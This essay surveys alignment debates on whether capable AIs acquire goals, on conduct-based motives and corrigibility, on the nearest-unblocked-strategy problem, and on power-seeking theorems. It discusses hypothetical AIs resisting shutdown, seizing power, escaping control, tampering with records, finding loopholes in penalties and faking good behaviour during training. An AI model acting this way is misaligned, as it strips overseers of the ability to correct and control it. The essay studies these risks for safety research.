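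Soares argues that nobody can write out a full plan for a hard task in advance. This is a good objection to an AI that answers once, but a commenter pointed out that people can keep asking as events unfold, and saw no reason why asking many times should have very different properties from asking once. The commenter also described another way to train an AI for a six-month objective, in which a person reviews each hour of its work and rates how useful the actions seem for the objective. The AI might then come to want good ratings, or something else, rather than the result six months away. This could make it less effective, perhaps much less, but the commenter did not think anyone had shown that the loss must be large. Similarly, a company can pursue a long-term strategy with employees who think only about this week's work, as long as a manager keeps redirecting them.

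Looking only at the model could still be a mistake. A commenter who was trying to state Soares's side fairly distinguished the model from the larger system, which includes the software that calls it. The system might have worrying wants even if the model had none. As problems get more complicated, it becomes more efficient to let the whole system deal with obstacles itself, so developers have a reason to give it more freedom to act. If they did this often enough, the system could become dangerous without containing a model that had its own goals, though the commenter thought strong forces would prevent this. Another commenter thought it hardly mattered whether wants would emerge on their own, because agency is useful and fairly easy to add, so people would quickly build it in.

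Some hard tasks may also involve less steering than others. One commenter accepted Soares's argument for tasks that require responses to surprising events, but doubted that it applied to design. An AI might produce a rocket design in a single pass, much as a language model answers a question. Human engineers would build a prototype, notice what they had left out of the specification, and send the AI a better version. They might sometimes accept a design that only appeared to do what they wanted, but the process would not strongly favor such designs.

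The commenter expected Yudkowsky to reply that design has the same structure as any other long task. An engineer tries an idea, finds out why it fails and changes it, whether in a workshop or in their head. On this view, an AI that designs well without this process is implausible, or at least not the kind that developers would build first. The commenter found this less convincing as language models improved, since a large enough network might do by something like intuition what people can do only by careful reflection.

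### Wanting whatever it is told to want

Christiano accused Soares of using two definitions of wanting. If an AI wants X only in the sense that it finds good strategies for X when prompted to, people can change what it wants by changing the prompt. Arguments for AI risk usually assume that people cannot control or test for what the AI wants. Christiano called it "a sleight of hand" to establish the weak sense of wanting by definition and then conclude that the AI will undermine its own safety tests.

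A commenter whose views were close to Soares's answered that an AI that wants whatever it is told to want would be very safe, but would still want something. The post's title refers only to wanting, not to wanting that is hidden or uncontrollable. So people should first settle whether competence at long tasks brings wants, and then argue about whether future systems' wants will be visible and open to change.

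This seems a fair defence of the title, but it loses much of what made the argument alarming. The post later describes an AI that pursues neither what its developers trained it to pursue nor what they asked for. To show that an AI would behave this way, Soares needs his second claim, about mismatched wants, which the near-tautology does not support.

The two sides were closer on the practical question. One of Soares's critics gave two reasons why the language-model agents of 2023 posed little risk from hidden objectives: people had written the software that directed the agents, and people could read the agents' intermediate goals in the models' written reasoning. The critic accepted that both reasons would weaken if most of an agent's ability came from reinforcement learning. The commenter on Soares's side doubted that an agent's wants would stay so easy to see and control under heavy reinforcement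 learning.

In Christiano's version of the argument, a system that gets high reward in a wide variety of situations is particularly likely to want reward, or something that reliably goes along with it. He considered this much closer to a tautology than Soares's claim. He thought the tendency grows with general competence, not specifically with the ability to do long tasks, and that each new language model provides evidence about it.

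Another critic asked for predictions that would distinguish Soares's theory from its rivals, and made one. The critic was 70% confident that by 1 December 2025 an AI would be able to write novels that readers preferred at least half the time to a random novel from a typical American bookshop. The critic was also 85% confident that, if this happened, an AI about as "tool-like" as GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could do it. Others objected that nobody had said how to measure "tool-like", which was the main point in dispute.

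### A target for one task, a standing goal and a terminal motivation

One reply to Soares was that a person can think up plans for destroying the world without wanting to destroy it. His defenders agreed and said Soares would too, because he claims only that the planner must want something. A person who thinks up such plans has some other reason, perhaps to win an argument. The defenders expected that an AI good enough at answering hard and varied questions would also have goals, and that answering questions was unlikely to be the main one. This expectation goes beyond the argument about obstacles. That argument could support any of three conclusions.

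Suppose an AI has to run a company for a year and make it profitable. If profit were a target for that task only, the AI would pursue it despite lawsuits and power cuts until the year ended. If profit were a standing goal, the AI would still favour it in later, unrelated tasks, such as planning a birthday party. If profit were a terminal motivation, the AI would value it for its own sake, not because the owners had asked for it. A motive can be standing without being terminal, as when a security guard protects the same bank every night for the wages. A terminal motive can also be brief, as when someone listening to a song wants to hear the end for its own sake and forgets about it a minute later.

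Soares makes a good case that the system as a whole, at least, holds a target while it does a hard task. His argument does not show that the system has a standing goal, because the next task can come with a different target. It also does not show that the system has a terminal motivation, because his definition of wanting excludes any claim about why the system keeps going.

*Two Tales of AI Takeover* examines the gap between the first of these and the other two. The essay, which is sceptical of two well-known stories of how AI might seize control, grants that future AIs will have goals in a fairly ordinary sense. Suppose scientists have trained a rat to walk three steps to a lever and press it when a note sounds. They then put the rat six steps away. If it walks six steps and presses the lever, they can predict its behaviour better by treating it as an agent that is after food than as a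 machine that takes three steps. Developers train AIs to be similarly consistent within a task and flexible about how they do it.

The takeover stories require an assumption that the essay calls consequentialist planning. Under this assumption, training by default produces an AI that prefers certain outcomes, keeps the same preferences across situations, and cares about what happens after the current training episode (one attempt at one task). The AI then chooses its outputs because it judges that they will best satisfy those preferences. This assumption is much stronger than the search claim, and the essay argues that it needs its own defence. An AI could plan well in every episode while taking its goal from the prompt each time.

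The mistake to avoid is a familiar one in logic. Write *e* for an episode and *o* for an outcome. The first of these statements does not imply the second:

$$\forall e\,\exists o:\ \text{the AI pursues } o \text{ in } e$$

$$\exists o\,\forall e:\ \text{the AI pursues } o \text{ in } e$$

Gillen and Barnett argued that an AI able to overcome diverse obstacles will optimise for outcomes. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* objects that an AI can pursue some outcome in each task without pursuing the same outcome in all of them, just as everyone has a mother but no one woman is the mother of everyone. Success at many long tasks supports only the claim that the AI pursues some outcome in each, while a standing goal requires a single outcome that it pursues throughout. The objection applies equally well to Soares's argument.

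The essay also considers a reply that it pieces together from Yudkowsky's remarks. If an AI behaves well across many tasks, something inside it must be selecting its outputs by a consistent criterion, and that criterion might amount to a fixed set of preferences about the world. The essay accepts that there is a consistent criterion but rejects the conclusion about preferences. The criterion might be to do the requested task in a helpful, harmless and honest way. This would lead the AI to make sure that someone gets to a meeting next Thursday in one episode, and to investigate a scientific question in another. The meeting takes place after the conversation has ended, so the AI does care about later events, but only because of the request. A utility function that fits the AI's behaviour can always be found afterwards, but the argument works only if the AI operates by optimising a fixed one.

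A temporary target might still become permanent, because an AI has the reason Bostrom gave for keeping its present goals. The essay answers that other reasons can outweigh this one. Someone who likes money has some reason to rob a badly guarded bank, but won't do it if robbery conflicts with their other values. Likewise, an AI that took up a target to help someone would have little reason to keep it against that person's wishes.

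Instrumental convergence can arise without a standing goal. Joe Carlsmith's list of conditions in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* requires that the AI care about some outcome enough for power to be helpful, but he says explicitly that it may care about the outcome merely as a means. The AI must also have enough time to gain the power and use it. An AI with five minutes to fetch coffee has no use for taking over the world if that would take longer. An AI with a year to make money could find money, influence and freedom from interference useful, even if it has that goal for only one task.

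The end of the task does not guarantee safety either. A commenter on *Two Tales of AI Takeover* pointed out that an AI able to hack its surroundings could extend an episode for as long as it wanted. It could also spend the first half of the episode building a second AI to take over the world for it. In another of the commenter's examples, an unlucky typo in an innocuous page of text turns one copy of an AI into a paperclip maximiser. That copy breaks into other computers and gives the same page to more copies of itself. The goal persists even though it came from a single prompt and was never part of the underlying model.

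A standing goal matters more for deceptive alignment, one of the essay's two takeover stories, in which an AI behaves well during training so it can pursue a different goal later. An AI whose target disappears with the task has no reason to wait, and the same commenter agreed that this story requires preferences about what happens beyond the episode. Soares's argument therefore gives some support to the fear that an AI will grab resources during a long project, but much less to the fear that it will wait through many projects before acting.

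An AI may care about things other than its target, even while working on a project. In his review of Soares's post, Byrnes wrote that it does not prove that disaster is coming, and he listed some ways to avoid disaster that the post does not discuss. People could decline to build AIs that pursue distant goals on their own, or could try to build AIs whose wants do not lead them to turn on people. An AI could also want both to finish a long task and to act with integrity while doing it, as people often do. If it wanted to act with integrity strongly enough, it would do so whenever the two conflicted.

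## The view that a planner can be moved by how it acts as well as by results

Many people want to finish what they start and also refuse to lie or cheat along the way. Whether an AI could have the same mix of motives depends partly on whether a capable mind would naturally care about rules of conduct. Ngo raised this question early in his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky.

### Obedience and the rule book

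Deontology judges acts by whether they follow rules rather than by their results. Ngo suggested that something like it is a fairly natural way for minds to operate, and that a mind could as plausibly have obedience as its rough goal as making paperclips. If developers trained an AI on a lot of data that rewarded obedience, he expected obedience to become about as strong in the AI as the survival instinct is in humans. People sometimes act against that instinct, but he thought obedience that strong would be a good start.

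Yudkowsky asked, ironically, whether Ngo meant as strong as the human instinct to maximise genetic fitness, which humans do not have. Ngo replied that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could hardly have given them the goal of maximising it. Yudkowsky still expected that training an AI hard for one thing would make it want whatever had correlated with that thing during training. Ngo said the usual example was an AI that does whatever gets a high rating from people, whether or not they want it.

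Yudkowsky also thought it would be easier to train an AI to pursue paperclips than to obey, even if training instilled exactly what it rewarded. He argued that a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer because the world is complicated, so even a simple goal takes complicated behaviour to achieve. People who don't trust a bureaucrat to reason honestly about a goal work out the right actions themselves and write them down as rules. To do as well as a mind that observes and plans for itself, the book would need a rule for every situation that called for a different action. If only thirty yes-or-no facts mattered, there would be 2^30 combinations of them, or more than a billion.

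Ngo accepted all of this and said that his first claim had been far too general, since rules cannot replace planning. But he still did not see why a high-level goal about results should be more natural than one about conduct. At their next session, Yudkowsky said that people might not understand why he found obedience unnatural until they had tried to design an obedient agent themselves and failed.

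The rule-book argument is convincing about rules meant to replace planning. It is less convincing about the engineer who will not cheat on an emissions test. She needs only one rule, against deceiving the examiners, and she uses planning to work out how to clean up the exhaust. Her rule can be short because it only has to eliminate plans and because she already understands what deception is. An AI would also need to understand deception and to apply the concept in situations its training did not cover.

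Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI safety, read the discussion and added a reason to want such agents. He thought rule-followers are easier to reason about and therefore easier to trust. In his view, people are right to prefer that others follow rules, and are happy to accept some loss of competence in return. Ngo agreed that this was a good reason to want AIs that follow rules at some high level. Tallinn's argument suggests that developers and customers would have a use for such AIs, though it doesn't show that training would produce them.

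### Judging a plan on paperclips and on human control

Later in 2021, Byrnes proposed a way to combine the two kinds of motive. MIRI and others had spent years looking for a utility function that would make an AI accept being switched off, without either resisting or trying to bring it about. Byrnes suspected that this was hopeless if the function could look only at future states. (A commenter pointed out that several of the papers had used functions that also covered actions and observations along the way, and Byrnes corrected his account.)

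His proposal, in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, is a deliberately simplified paperclip maximiser that people can still correct. It assesses each possible plan in three steps:

1. It judges how well the plan fits the concept "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips in the universe".
2. It judges how well the plan fits the concept "the humans will remain in control".
3. It combines the two judgements, perhaps as a weighted average, and picks a plan that does well on both.

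This AI still chooses by outcome search, but its scoring rule includes something other than the end result.

The word "remain" is essential. Let *h* be a course of events, and let *s(h)* be the state of the world long after the plan is over. An AI with only future-state preferences scores *h* by some function *u* of *s(h)*. Suppose that people keep control throughout *h*₁, while in *h*₂ the AI seizes control tomorrow and later hands everything back. If the two end in the same state, then

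$$s(h_1)=s(h_2)\;\Rightarrow\;u(s(h_1))=u(s(h_2))$$

No choice of *u* can make the AI prefer *h*₁, even though humans remain in control only in *h*₁. Byrnes later gave a more vivid example in a comment on *Foom & Doom 2*. An AI that wants him to end up with power might do best to lock him somewhere safe, gather as much power as possible and give it to him afterwards. It could not do this if it wanted him to have power continuously.

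One commenter objected that the end state might contain a record of how it came about. If a logbook recorded every event, an AI could have preferences about history by having preferences about what the logbook will say. Byrnes answered that if the AI can tamper with the logbook, it will, which is the behaviour people are worried about. If the logbook is perfect and the AI cannot tamper with it, the AI in effect has preferences about history, and the logbook is an implementation detail. He also accepted that, because the laws of physics are reversible, any ranking of histories corresponds to some ranking of exact arrangements of atoms at a later time. But that ranking would be unimaginably complicated, so he claims only that nobody could realistically write down a ranking of end states that captures "remain in control".

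Another commenter argued that even a ranking of histories leaves something out. Suppose an AI prefers histories in which someone presses its off-switch and it turns off to histories in which someone presses the switch and the AI keeps running. It could satisfy this preference by making sure that nobody ever presses the switch. But people being in control means that the AI would turn off if they wanted it to, even at times when they don't. According to work by the researcher Alex Turner that the same commenter cited, preferences about histories can lead to even more power-seeking than preferences about states. Byrnes replied that the concept he had in mind would involve causes and what would have happened otherwise. An AI that cares about something besides the end result can therefore still seek power, unless what it cares about also counts against doing so.

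### Three objections to the proposal

Byrnes raised three objections himself. The first was that the AI has to learn the two concepts, and they may break down in strange situations. He suggested that it could learn them as people do, from books and videos, and could notice when the associations that make up a concept stop holding. It could then give the plan a lower score or ask a human. He called this a hard and open problem. He was also not sure that "the humans will remain in control" was exactly the right concept, and gave "I'm being helpful" as another candidate.

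A commenter thought that the planning part of such an AI would learn to fool the part that recognises human control. Byrnes compared the AI to a woman called Sally who wants to save the rainforest. She judges her plans by a concept in her own head, and she would refuse a machine that made her falsely believe she had succeeded. He worried instead that an AI could sincerely want humans to remain in control but mean something by it that its developers would reject. In the same way, Sally and her colleague Ahmed might both want to save the rainforest but disagree about whether moving every tree and animal to another planet would count, or razing the forest and simulating it atom by atom.

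The next objection was that the AI might alter itself, or build a successor, so that people could no longer correct it. Byrnes replied that a plan to do this would score very badly on human control, so the AI would not choose it, though it might still do so by accident. (Whether mixed motives would survive a long process of self-examination is a further question.)

The last objection was that an AI with two concerns could not compete with an AI that had only one. Byrnes answered that his AI could still invent things, debug its own code and carry out long plans without help. Humans, who also have mixed motives, have invented rocket engines. He accepted that an AI that cares only about paperclips will make more of them, but he thought any concern that limits what an AI will do puts it at a similar disadvantage. For example, an AI that wants humans to flourish is less powerful than one that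 is free to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere to stop its machines from rusting.

Humans are good evidence that a planner with mixed motives can be very capable, but weaker evidence that it would be safe, because humans have also seized power and an AI could have far better opportunities to do so than any human has had.

### Why Byrnes also wants some concern for outcomes

A commenter suggested going further and building AIs with no preferences about the outside world. Byrnes described himself as stuck between two views. He took Yudkowsky to expect AIs that decide purely by their preferences about the future, while other people hoped that powerful AIs would have no such preferences.

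He disagreed with the second group because he doubted their AIs would be powerful enough. He expected somebody to build a dangerous AI that pursues outcomes sooner or later. A safe AI would need to help prevent this, for example by having original ideas about alignment or inventing powerful technology. He thought this work required an AI that reasons from ends to means and sets itself new subgoals. This argument goes from the search claim to a weak form of the motive claim, in which the AI values some outcomes but may also value other things.

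Byrnes returned to the subject in June 2025 in *Foom & Doom 2*, which is mostly pessimistic. He expects a future kind of AI, closer to the human brain than to a language model, that will be ruthless unless somebody finds a new way to prevent it. But he lists "impure consequentialism" among the reasons he is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. He strongly expects a superintelligent AI to have some preferences about the future, but thinks it could have other preferences too.

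He also answered the argument that single-minded AIs would defeat all the others. He expected one AI to become dominant, and it would need only enough concern for outcomes to get there. He thought an AI equivalent to a million very fast copies of von Neumann could stop any rival from appearing, even if it shared von Neumann's mixed motives. This addresses the worry about competition but offers little reassurance about power, because the AI in the example has taken control of the world's AI development. People would be safe only if its other motives governed what it did next.

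### Whether Byrnes describes Yudkowsky correctly

The 2025 post originally said that Yudkowsky and some others seem to expect a superintelligent AI to behave like a pure consequentialist, at least as a strong default. The alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen, who had commented on a draft, called this a straw man. He said none of the sources Byrnes linked supported it, and nobody he knew thought that AIs or rational people were limited to caring about the distant future.

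In one example from Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a restaurant customer keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another and ends up with the pizza they started with. Yudkowsky treats this as self-defeating. Byrnes replied that the customer might not care about pizza and might enjoy making the waiter run back and forth, in which case the money is well spent. Nobody can tell from an agent's behaviour that it is defeating its own purposes without assuming something about what those purposes are. Byrnes concluded that either Yudkowsky was assuming preferences about future states without saying so, or the essay was full of errors.

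Gillen answered that the essay usually makes clear what the agent in each example wants. The essay discusses someone who wants to feel certain while making a decision, and it does not call that preference improper even though it is not about the future. Another commenter said that Yudkowsky's utility functions cover whole histories of the world, and that he used "consequentialism" for the general need to search for solutions.

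Byrnes was unconvinced, but he added a caveat to the post and stopped making the claim. He guessed that Yudkowsky would answer correctly if asked directly what a utility function can cover, but that Yudkowsky had not applied the point to the rest of his thinking. Byrnes and Gillen agreed that advanced AIs would probably have mixed preferences.

The 2021 debate gives some support both to the reading that Yudkowsky thinks a capable AI could not have preferences about its conduct and to the reading that he expects training to make such preferences rare or fragile. His time machine example supports the first, because the machine selects its outputs only for the paperclips that result. But he also told Ngo that very little is necessarily true of all possible designs, so the second reading seems fairer. If it is right, he and Byrnes disagree mainly about how hard it would be to give an AI such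 preferences and make them last.

### Carlsmith's case for motives to refuse

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025), Joe Carlsmith argues that conduct preferences are also easier to get right. He published the essay shortly before he started work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and said he was speaking only for himself. The essay responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that training will give AIs a tangle of strange drives, and that a superintelligent AI acting on them would create a world worthless to humans.

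Carlsmith accepts that current methods cannot produce an AI whose long-term goals people would be happy to see it pursue without limit. But he thinks developers should aim for an AI that follows instructions safely. He uses "rogue" for behaviour such as resisting shutdown, escaping from the developers' control or taking over the world. Whether an AI goes rogue depends on the options it has and on four features of its motives:

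- its ambition, meaning how much it wants the power it could gain;
- its inhibition, meaning how averse it is to what it would have to do;
- its satisfaction with the best it can get by behaving well;
- its aversion to trying and failing.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that at least one of an AI's many preferences will probably be open-ended, so the AI could always satisfy it a little better with more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that this gives the AI a reason to take over but does not settle whether it will. The reason would be decisive if taking over involved almost no effort or risk. If it were difficult or risky, or meant doing things the AI was strongly averse to, the AI's other motives could outweigh it.

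He takes more seriously the possibility that people will make AIs ambitious on purpose. Customers will want AIs that work persistently towards results over several years. Some AIs, such as those that only watch for suspicious behaviour, could do without long-term goals, but others could not. Someone who wants an AI to make a lot of money without breaking the law therefore has to be able to tell it both things, and the AI has to care about obeying the law as well as making money.

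The motives Carlsmith describes apply to the action itself. An AI with a rule against lying checks whether what it is about to say is a lie, and if so, does not say it. It does not try to minimise the number of lies in the world, or even the number it tells. It would refuse to lie now even if it predicted that refusing would lead it to tell five lies later. Similarly, an AI that follows instructions in this way would accept an order to shut down, even though it could not follow any instructions afterwards.

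This is narrower than Byrnes's proposal, which considers the whole course of events, and the difference matters for instrumental convergence. An AI that wanted to minimise the number of lies it told over its lifetime would have a use for power, because power could help it avoid situations in which it would be tempted to lie. An AI that only refuses to lie at the moment of choice has no such use for power.

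An AI with these motives would still plan ten years ahead if someone told it to make money over that time, because following the instruction consists of doing that. Carlsmith calls this "constitutively instrumental". The AI doesn't value the money for its own sake or use it to cause something else it values. He compares the AI to a virtuous person who works hard to save children's lives because virtue requires it. Some philosophers think such a person should care more directly about the children, but Carlsmith suggests that this detachment might be desirable in an AI.

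### Why a refusal might tolerate more error

Suppose one AI cares about honesty and another about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that leads to the same behaviour throughout training. Carlsmith grants that the second AI is less predictable. But its concept may still match honesty in the unfamiliar cases that come up, just as two honest people can disagree about bizarre hypotheticals and both be trustworthy in practice.

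He compares this to recognising cats in photographs. An image classifier can identify cats in unfamiliar pictures even though its idea of a cat differs from a human's. Asking for the most cat-like image possible is a much harsher test, because searching for a maximum leads to images on which the two ideas disagree. Long-term goals are subject to this harsher test, since a powerful AI would look for the future that best satisfies them. A rule against lying works more like a filter. An honest person checks that an action is honest enough and then chooses on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action available.

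Carlsmith adds that even an AI that looked for the most schmonest action would probably not need to take over the world to perform it. He says people have argued, though not very rigorously, that slightly wrong values lead to a worthless future, but he has not seen a comparable argument that slightly wrong standards of conduct lead to a catastrophic grab for power.

Carlsmith concedes in a footnote, however, that mistakes in the exact boundaries of a concept are dangerous if the AI relies on those boundaries to restrain its pursuit of some other goal. An example is an AI that pursues profit subject to a rule against lying. He is more hopeful about an AI that pursues profit only because of a broad motive, such as following instructions. If that motive weakened in strange circumstances, the pursuit of profit might weaken too, which would make the AI less useful but not more dangerous.

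Carlsmith also takes some comfort from the fact that current models often behave well in situations outside their training. One commenter replied that this is weak evidence, because an AI that cared only about reward would also behave well as long as it could not escape its developers' control. Carlsmith doesn't rule this out. He assumes for his argument that the AI is not faking good behaviour, and he treats faking as a separate and serious risk. He also describes relying on strange motives in AIs smarter than humans as extremely dangerous.

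### The nearest unblocked strategy

Carlsmith says perhaps the most central worry in the literature is that an AI will find a way round its conduct preferences. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this with an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it becomes more intelligent, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. It turns to cocaine, then to a new drug not on any list. When they penalise all drugs given by the AI, it plans to build a separate machine to give them, then to pay humans to do so, and then to run an advertising campaign. Each time, the programmers extend the penalty and the AI goes back to being helpful. Eventually it becomes too capable for them to edit, and notices that it could alter people's brains directly.

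If *U* is the AI's utility function in a given round and *P* is the new penalty, the AI now looks for

$$x' = \underset{x}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;[\,U(x)-P(x)\,]$$

The forbidden plan scored well under *U*, and plans that closely resemble it usually do too, so the new best plan is likely to be the nearest unblocked strategy, meaning the most similar plan that *P* fails to catch.

The problem gets worse as the number of options grows. Someone who bans the centre square in noughts and crosses can check that no other square serves the same purpose, but nobody can list all the substitutes for heroin. Arbital notes that businesses do something similar when a government outlaws a profitable practice and they adopt one that barely complies with the new law. It recommends letting an AI choose only from kinds of plan that people have approved, instead of from everything they have not yet forbidden.

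Paul Christiano agreed in a comment that an AI that maximises something subject to a list of penalties looks doomed, so he didn't expect sensible developers to build one. Yudkowsky thought the underlying disagreement might be about whether advanced AIs will search a wide range of options for the highest-scoring one. If they do, he expected the problem to return in other designs.

The problem affects narrow conduct preferences more than broad ones. If the engineer's only rule is against software that recognises an emissions test, she can look for a mechanical device that does the same thing. If she objects to deceiving the examiners, that rules out the device as well as the software. She might still tune the engine to run cleanly at exactly the speeds used in the test, and tell herself that this is not deception. A broad concept blocks many more strategies than a list does, but it leaves borderline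 cases, and a strong search will find them if they lead to better results.

Carlsmith thinks the worry is most serious when an AI has very many ways to take over. Even perfect virtue might not help then, because an AI with ideal human scruples and some interest in the long-term future could look for a takeover that violated none of those scruples. His argument is therefore much stronger for AIs of intermediate ability than for a superintelligence. Because of this worry, he wants developers to restrict what AIs can do as well as what they are willing to do.

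He also notes that a conduct preference with too little weight will give way when the stakes are high, while one with too much will make the AI too cautious to be useful. An AI that will not lie might build another AI that will. Its concept of lying might also no longer apply once it understood the world in very different terms. In a December 2025 talk, after he had joined Anthropic, Carlsmith said that the core difficulty was the conflict between tenaciously pursuing a long-term result and refusing rogue ways to achieve it. He suggested that a safe AI might act like a conscientious objector, refusing to take part in something immoral but not trying to stop others from retraining it or shutting it down.

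One commenter on the November essay thought this conflict was a sign of the wrong design. The commenter argued that if an AI's main planning aims at results and its scruples only constrain that planning from outside, a sufficiently intelligent AI will find ways around them. In the commenter's view, "corrigible" originally described an AI that doesn't have this problem of unblocked strategies, because nothing in it works against human control. The commenter would prefer to aim the planning itself at keeping people in control.

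Byrnes had already objected to the idea of an AI that grudgingly follows rules while looking for loopholes. He argued that someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend uses all their intelligence to be one. Gillen replied that any planner with several goals looks for clever ways to achieve all of them at once, and that these can be loopholes even if the planner doesn't see them that way. He thought most people's refusal to murder seems firm because they also care about the suffering and death it would cause. He compared a preference purely about one's own conduct to disgust at picking up insects, which doesn't stop a person from asking someone else to do it.

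Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thought integrity was a better comparison than disgust. If an AI really valued honesty and loyalty, and its developers asked it to build a successor with the same values, he would expect it to try, or at least to tell them that it would not. Such an AI would not want to find loopholes. Gillen agreed, but said nobody knows how to build those motives so that they persist as the AI becomes more intelligent and gains more options. Greenblatt was more confident that developers could test for such motives, provided that the AI was not scheming. Byrnes is closer to Gillen on this point. In a later post, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he says the problem of what code would give an AI good motives towards other people is still unsolved.

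## The view that even valuing outcomes does not imply seeking power

Byrnes and Carlsmith want to give planners motives that would hold them back from seizing power. Some philosophers question whether there is a sound argument that planners would try to seize it. They suppose, for the sake of argument, that an AI plans by predicting results and values those results, but they argue that dangerous behaviour still does not follow.

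### From useful to catastrophic

Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence moves from what would help an agent to what the agent will probably do. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates these two claims and adds a stronger one that he thinks any argument for catastrophe needs:

- Goal Realization: several things, such as money or power, would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
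- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad tests the claims on himself. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He does pursue money in milder ways, and hopes to receive his salary every month. Few people would rob a bank, and fewer still want permanent control over humanity, which most people would find unappealing even if they could have it.

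The bank example depends on Thorstad having other values. Bostrom's AI that wants only to calculate the decimals of pi has no other values to weigh against the money, so it would need a different reason to leave the bank alone. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow gives a reason that does not require scruples. Being a billionaire would help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth and because he might fail. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to gather resources first, since that would delay the delivery.

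Some people have told Gallow that a superintelligence would face much smaller drawbacks in getting power. He replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so they are assuming something about its desires. This seems right about the value of time, but the risk of failure falls as an agent becomes more capable, whatever the agent wants.

The usual argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is that AIs will be misaligned, meaning that they will have goals people did not intend. Thorstad points out that an AI that slightly overvalued green tea would also be misaligned. The argument works only if the AI hardly cares about human disempowerment, or wants something else so much that getting it would outweigh the harm. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours to run trials. Thorstad asked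 GPT-4o, by then far from the best language model, whether it would do this, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

The answer shows that the model understands what is wrong with the plan, but it is weaker evidence of what a model would do if it could carry out the plan. Still, Thorstad is right that the size of the error matters. An AI could value only outcomes and still leave people in charge, if human freedom were among the outcomes it valued most.

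### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Because informal arguments have left many people unconvinced, some researchers have tried to prove that power-seeking is the norm. The best-known theorem is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The paper models the world as a finite set of states. Each state has a reward, and actions take the agent from one state to another. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward.

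For example, suppose an agent has to go left or right. Going left leads to a room from which it can reach any of three end states, *A*, *B* and *C*, and stay there for good. Going right leads to a single end state, *D*, in which the agent is off. If the four end states get the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 in random order, each is equally likely to get the 4, so the best end state is on the left three times in four.

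Turner and his co-authors start with any assignment of values and consider every way of rearranging it, so they do not need to assume that values are random. If an assignment makes *D* the best end state, swapping *D*'s value with *A*'s makes *A* the best, and the same works for *B* and *C*. Four different values can be distributed in 24 ways. Shutdown is best in 6 of them, and going left is best in the other 18. "Most goals" therefore means most rearrangements of any given goal.

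The 2021 theorem established only that at least half of the rearrangements favour the branch with more options. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) raised this bound to three-quarters for avoiding shutdown in a toy environment much like the one above. The fraction grows with the number of options. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who stays alive can reach thousands of final situations, and Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately.

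The theorem also needs a definition of power. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\,[\,V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\,]$$

Here *R* is a reward function, *V*\* is the most reward the agent could collect from *s* onwards, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Subtracting *R(s)* removes the reward for where the agent already is, and the fraction in front turns a total into an average per step. If the value of each end state is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the left-hand room has a power of 3/4, the expected value of the best of three draws, and *D* has a power of 1/2, the expected value of a single draw.

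The theorem does not depend on the search claim. It describes which actions are best for a given reward function, so it applies equally to a planner and to a lookup table that lists those actions. But it does assume a form of the motive claim, because reward depends only on states, and the shutdown results concern only where the agent spends its time in the long run. The theorem would not cover an agent that also cared about its own conduct unless the states recorded what it had done.

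The paper notes other limits. Trained systems rarely behave optimally, and designers try to choose good reward functions instead of picking them blindly. The step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources at the expense of others is a conjecture.

### Thorstad's objections to the theorem

Thorstad argues that the theorem supports the wrong premise. If an AI already had aims that would disempower humanity, a tendency to avoid shutdown would explain why people could not simply switch it off, but not why it had those aims. In the theorem, "power" means only the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and an agent might want that because it wants to save the whales. This is a good objection to using the theorem as evidence for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. But resisting shutdown is still a kind of power-seeking, and it would worry the people trying to correct the AI.

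Another objection is that the count depends on how someone draws the map. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland had ten states and replaced *D* in the small case, there would be thirteen end states, and the best would be in Dreamland ten times in thirteen. By the theorem's reasoning, most agents would then choose to go there.

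If that conclusion is right, we can easily remove the danger by telling AIs about Dreamland. If it is wrong, this is probably because a sensible agent would see that all the ways of counting sheep are much alike and value them about equally. But then the number of states on each side is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and the same is true in the original case with a single shutdown state. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this second answer.

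He also doubts that we can learn anything about an agent by rearranging its values. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been one. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime. The same might be true of an AI that learned its values from reasonably good training.

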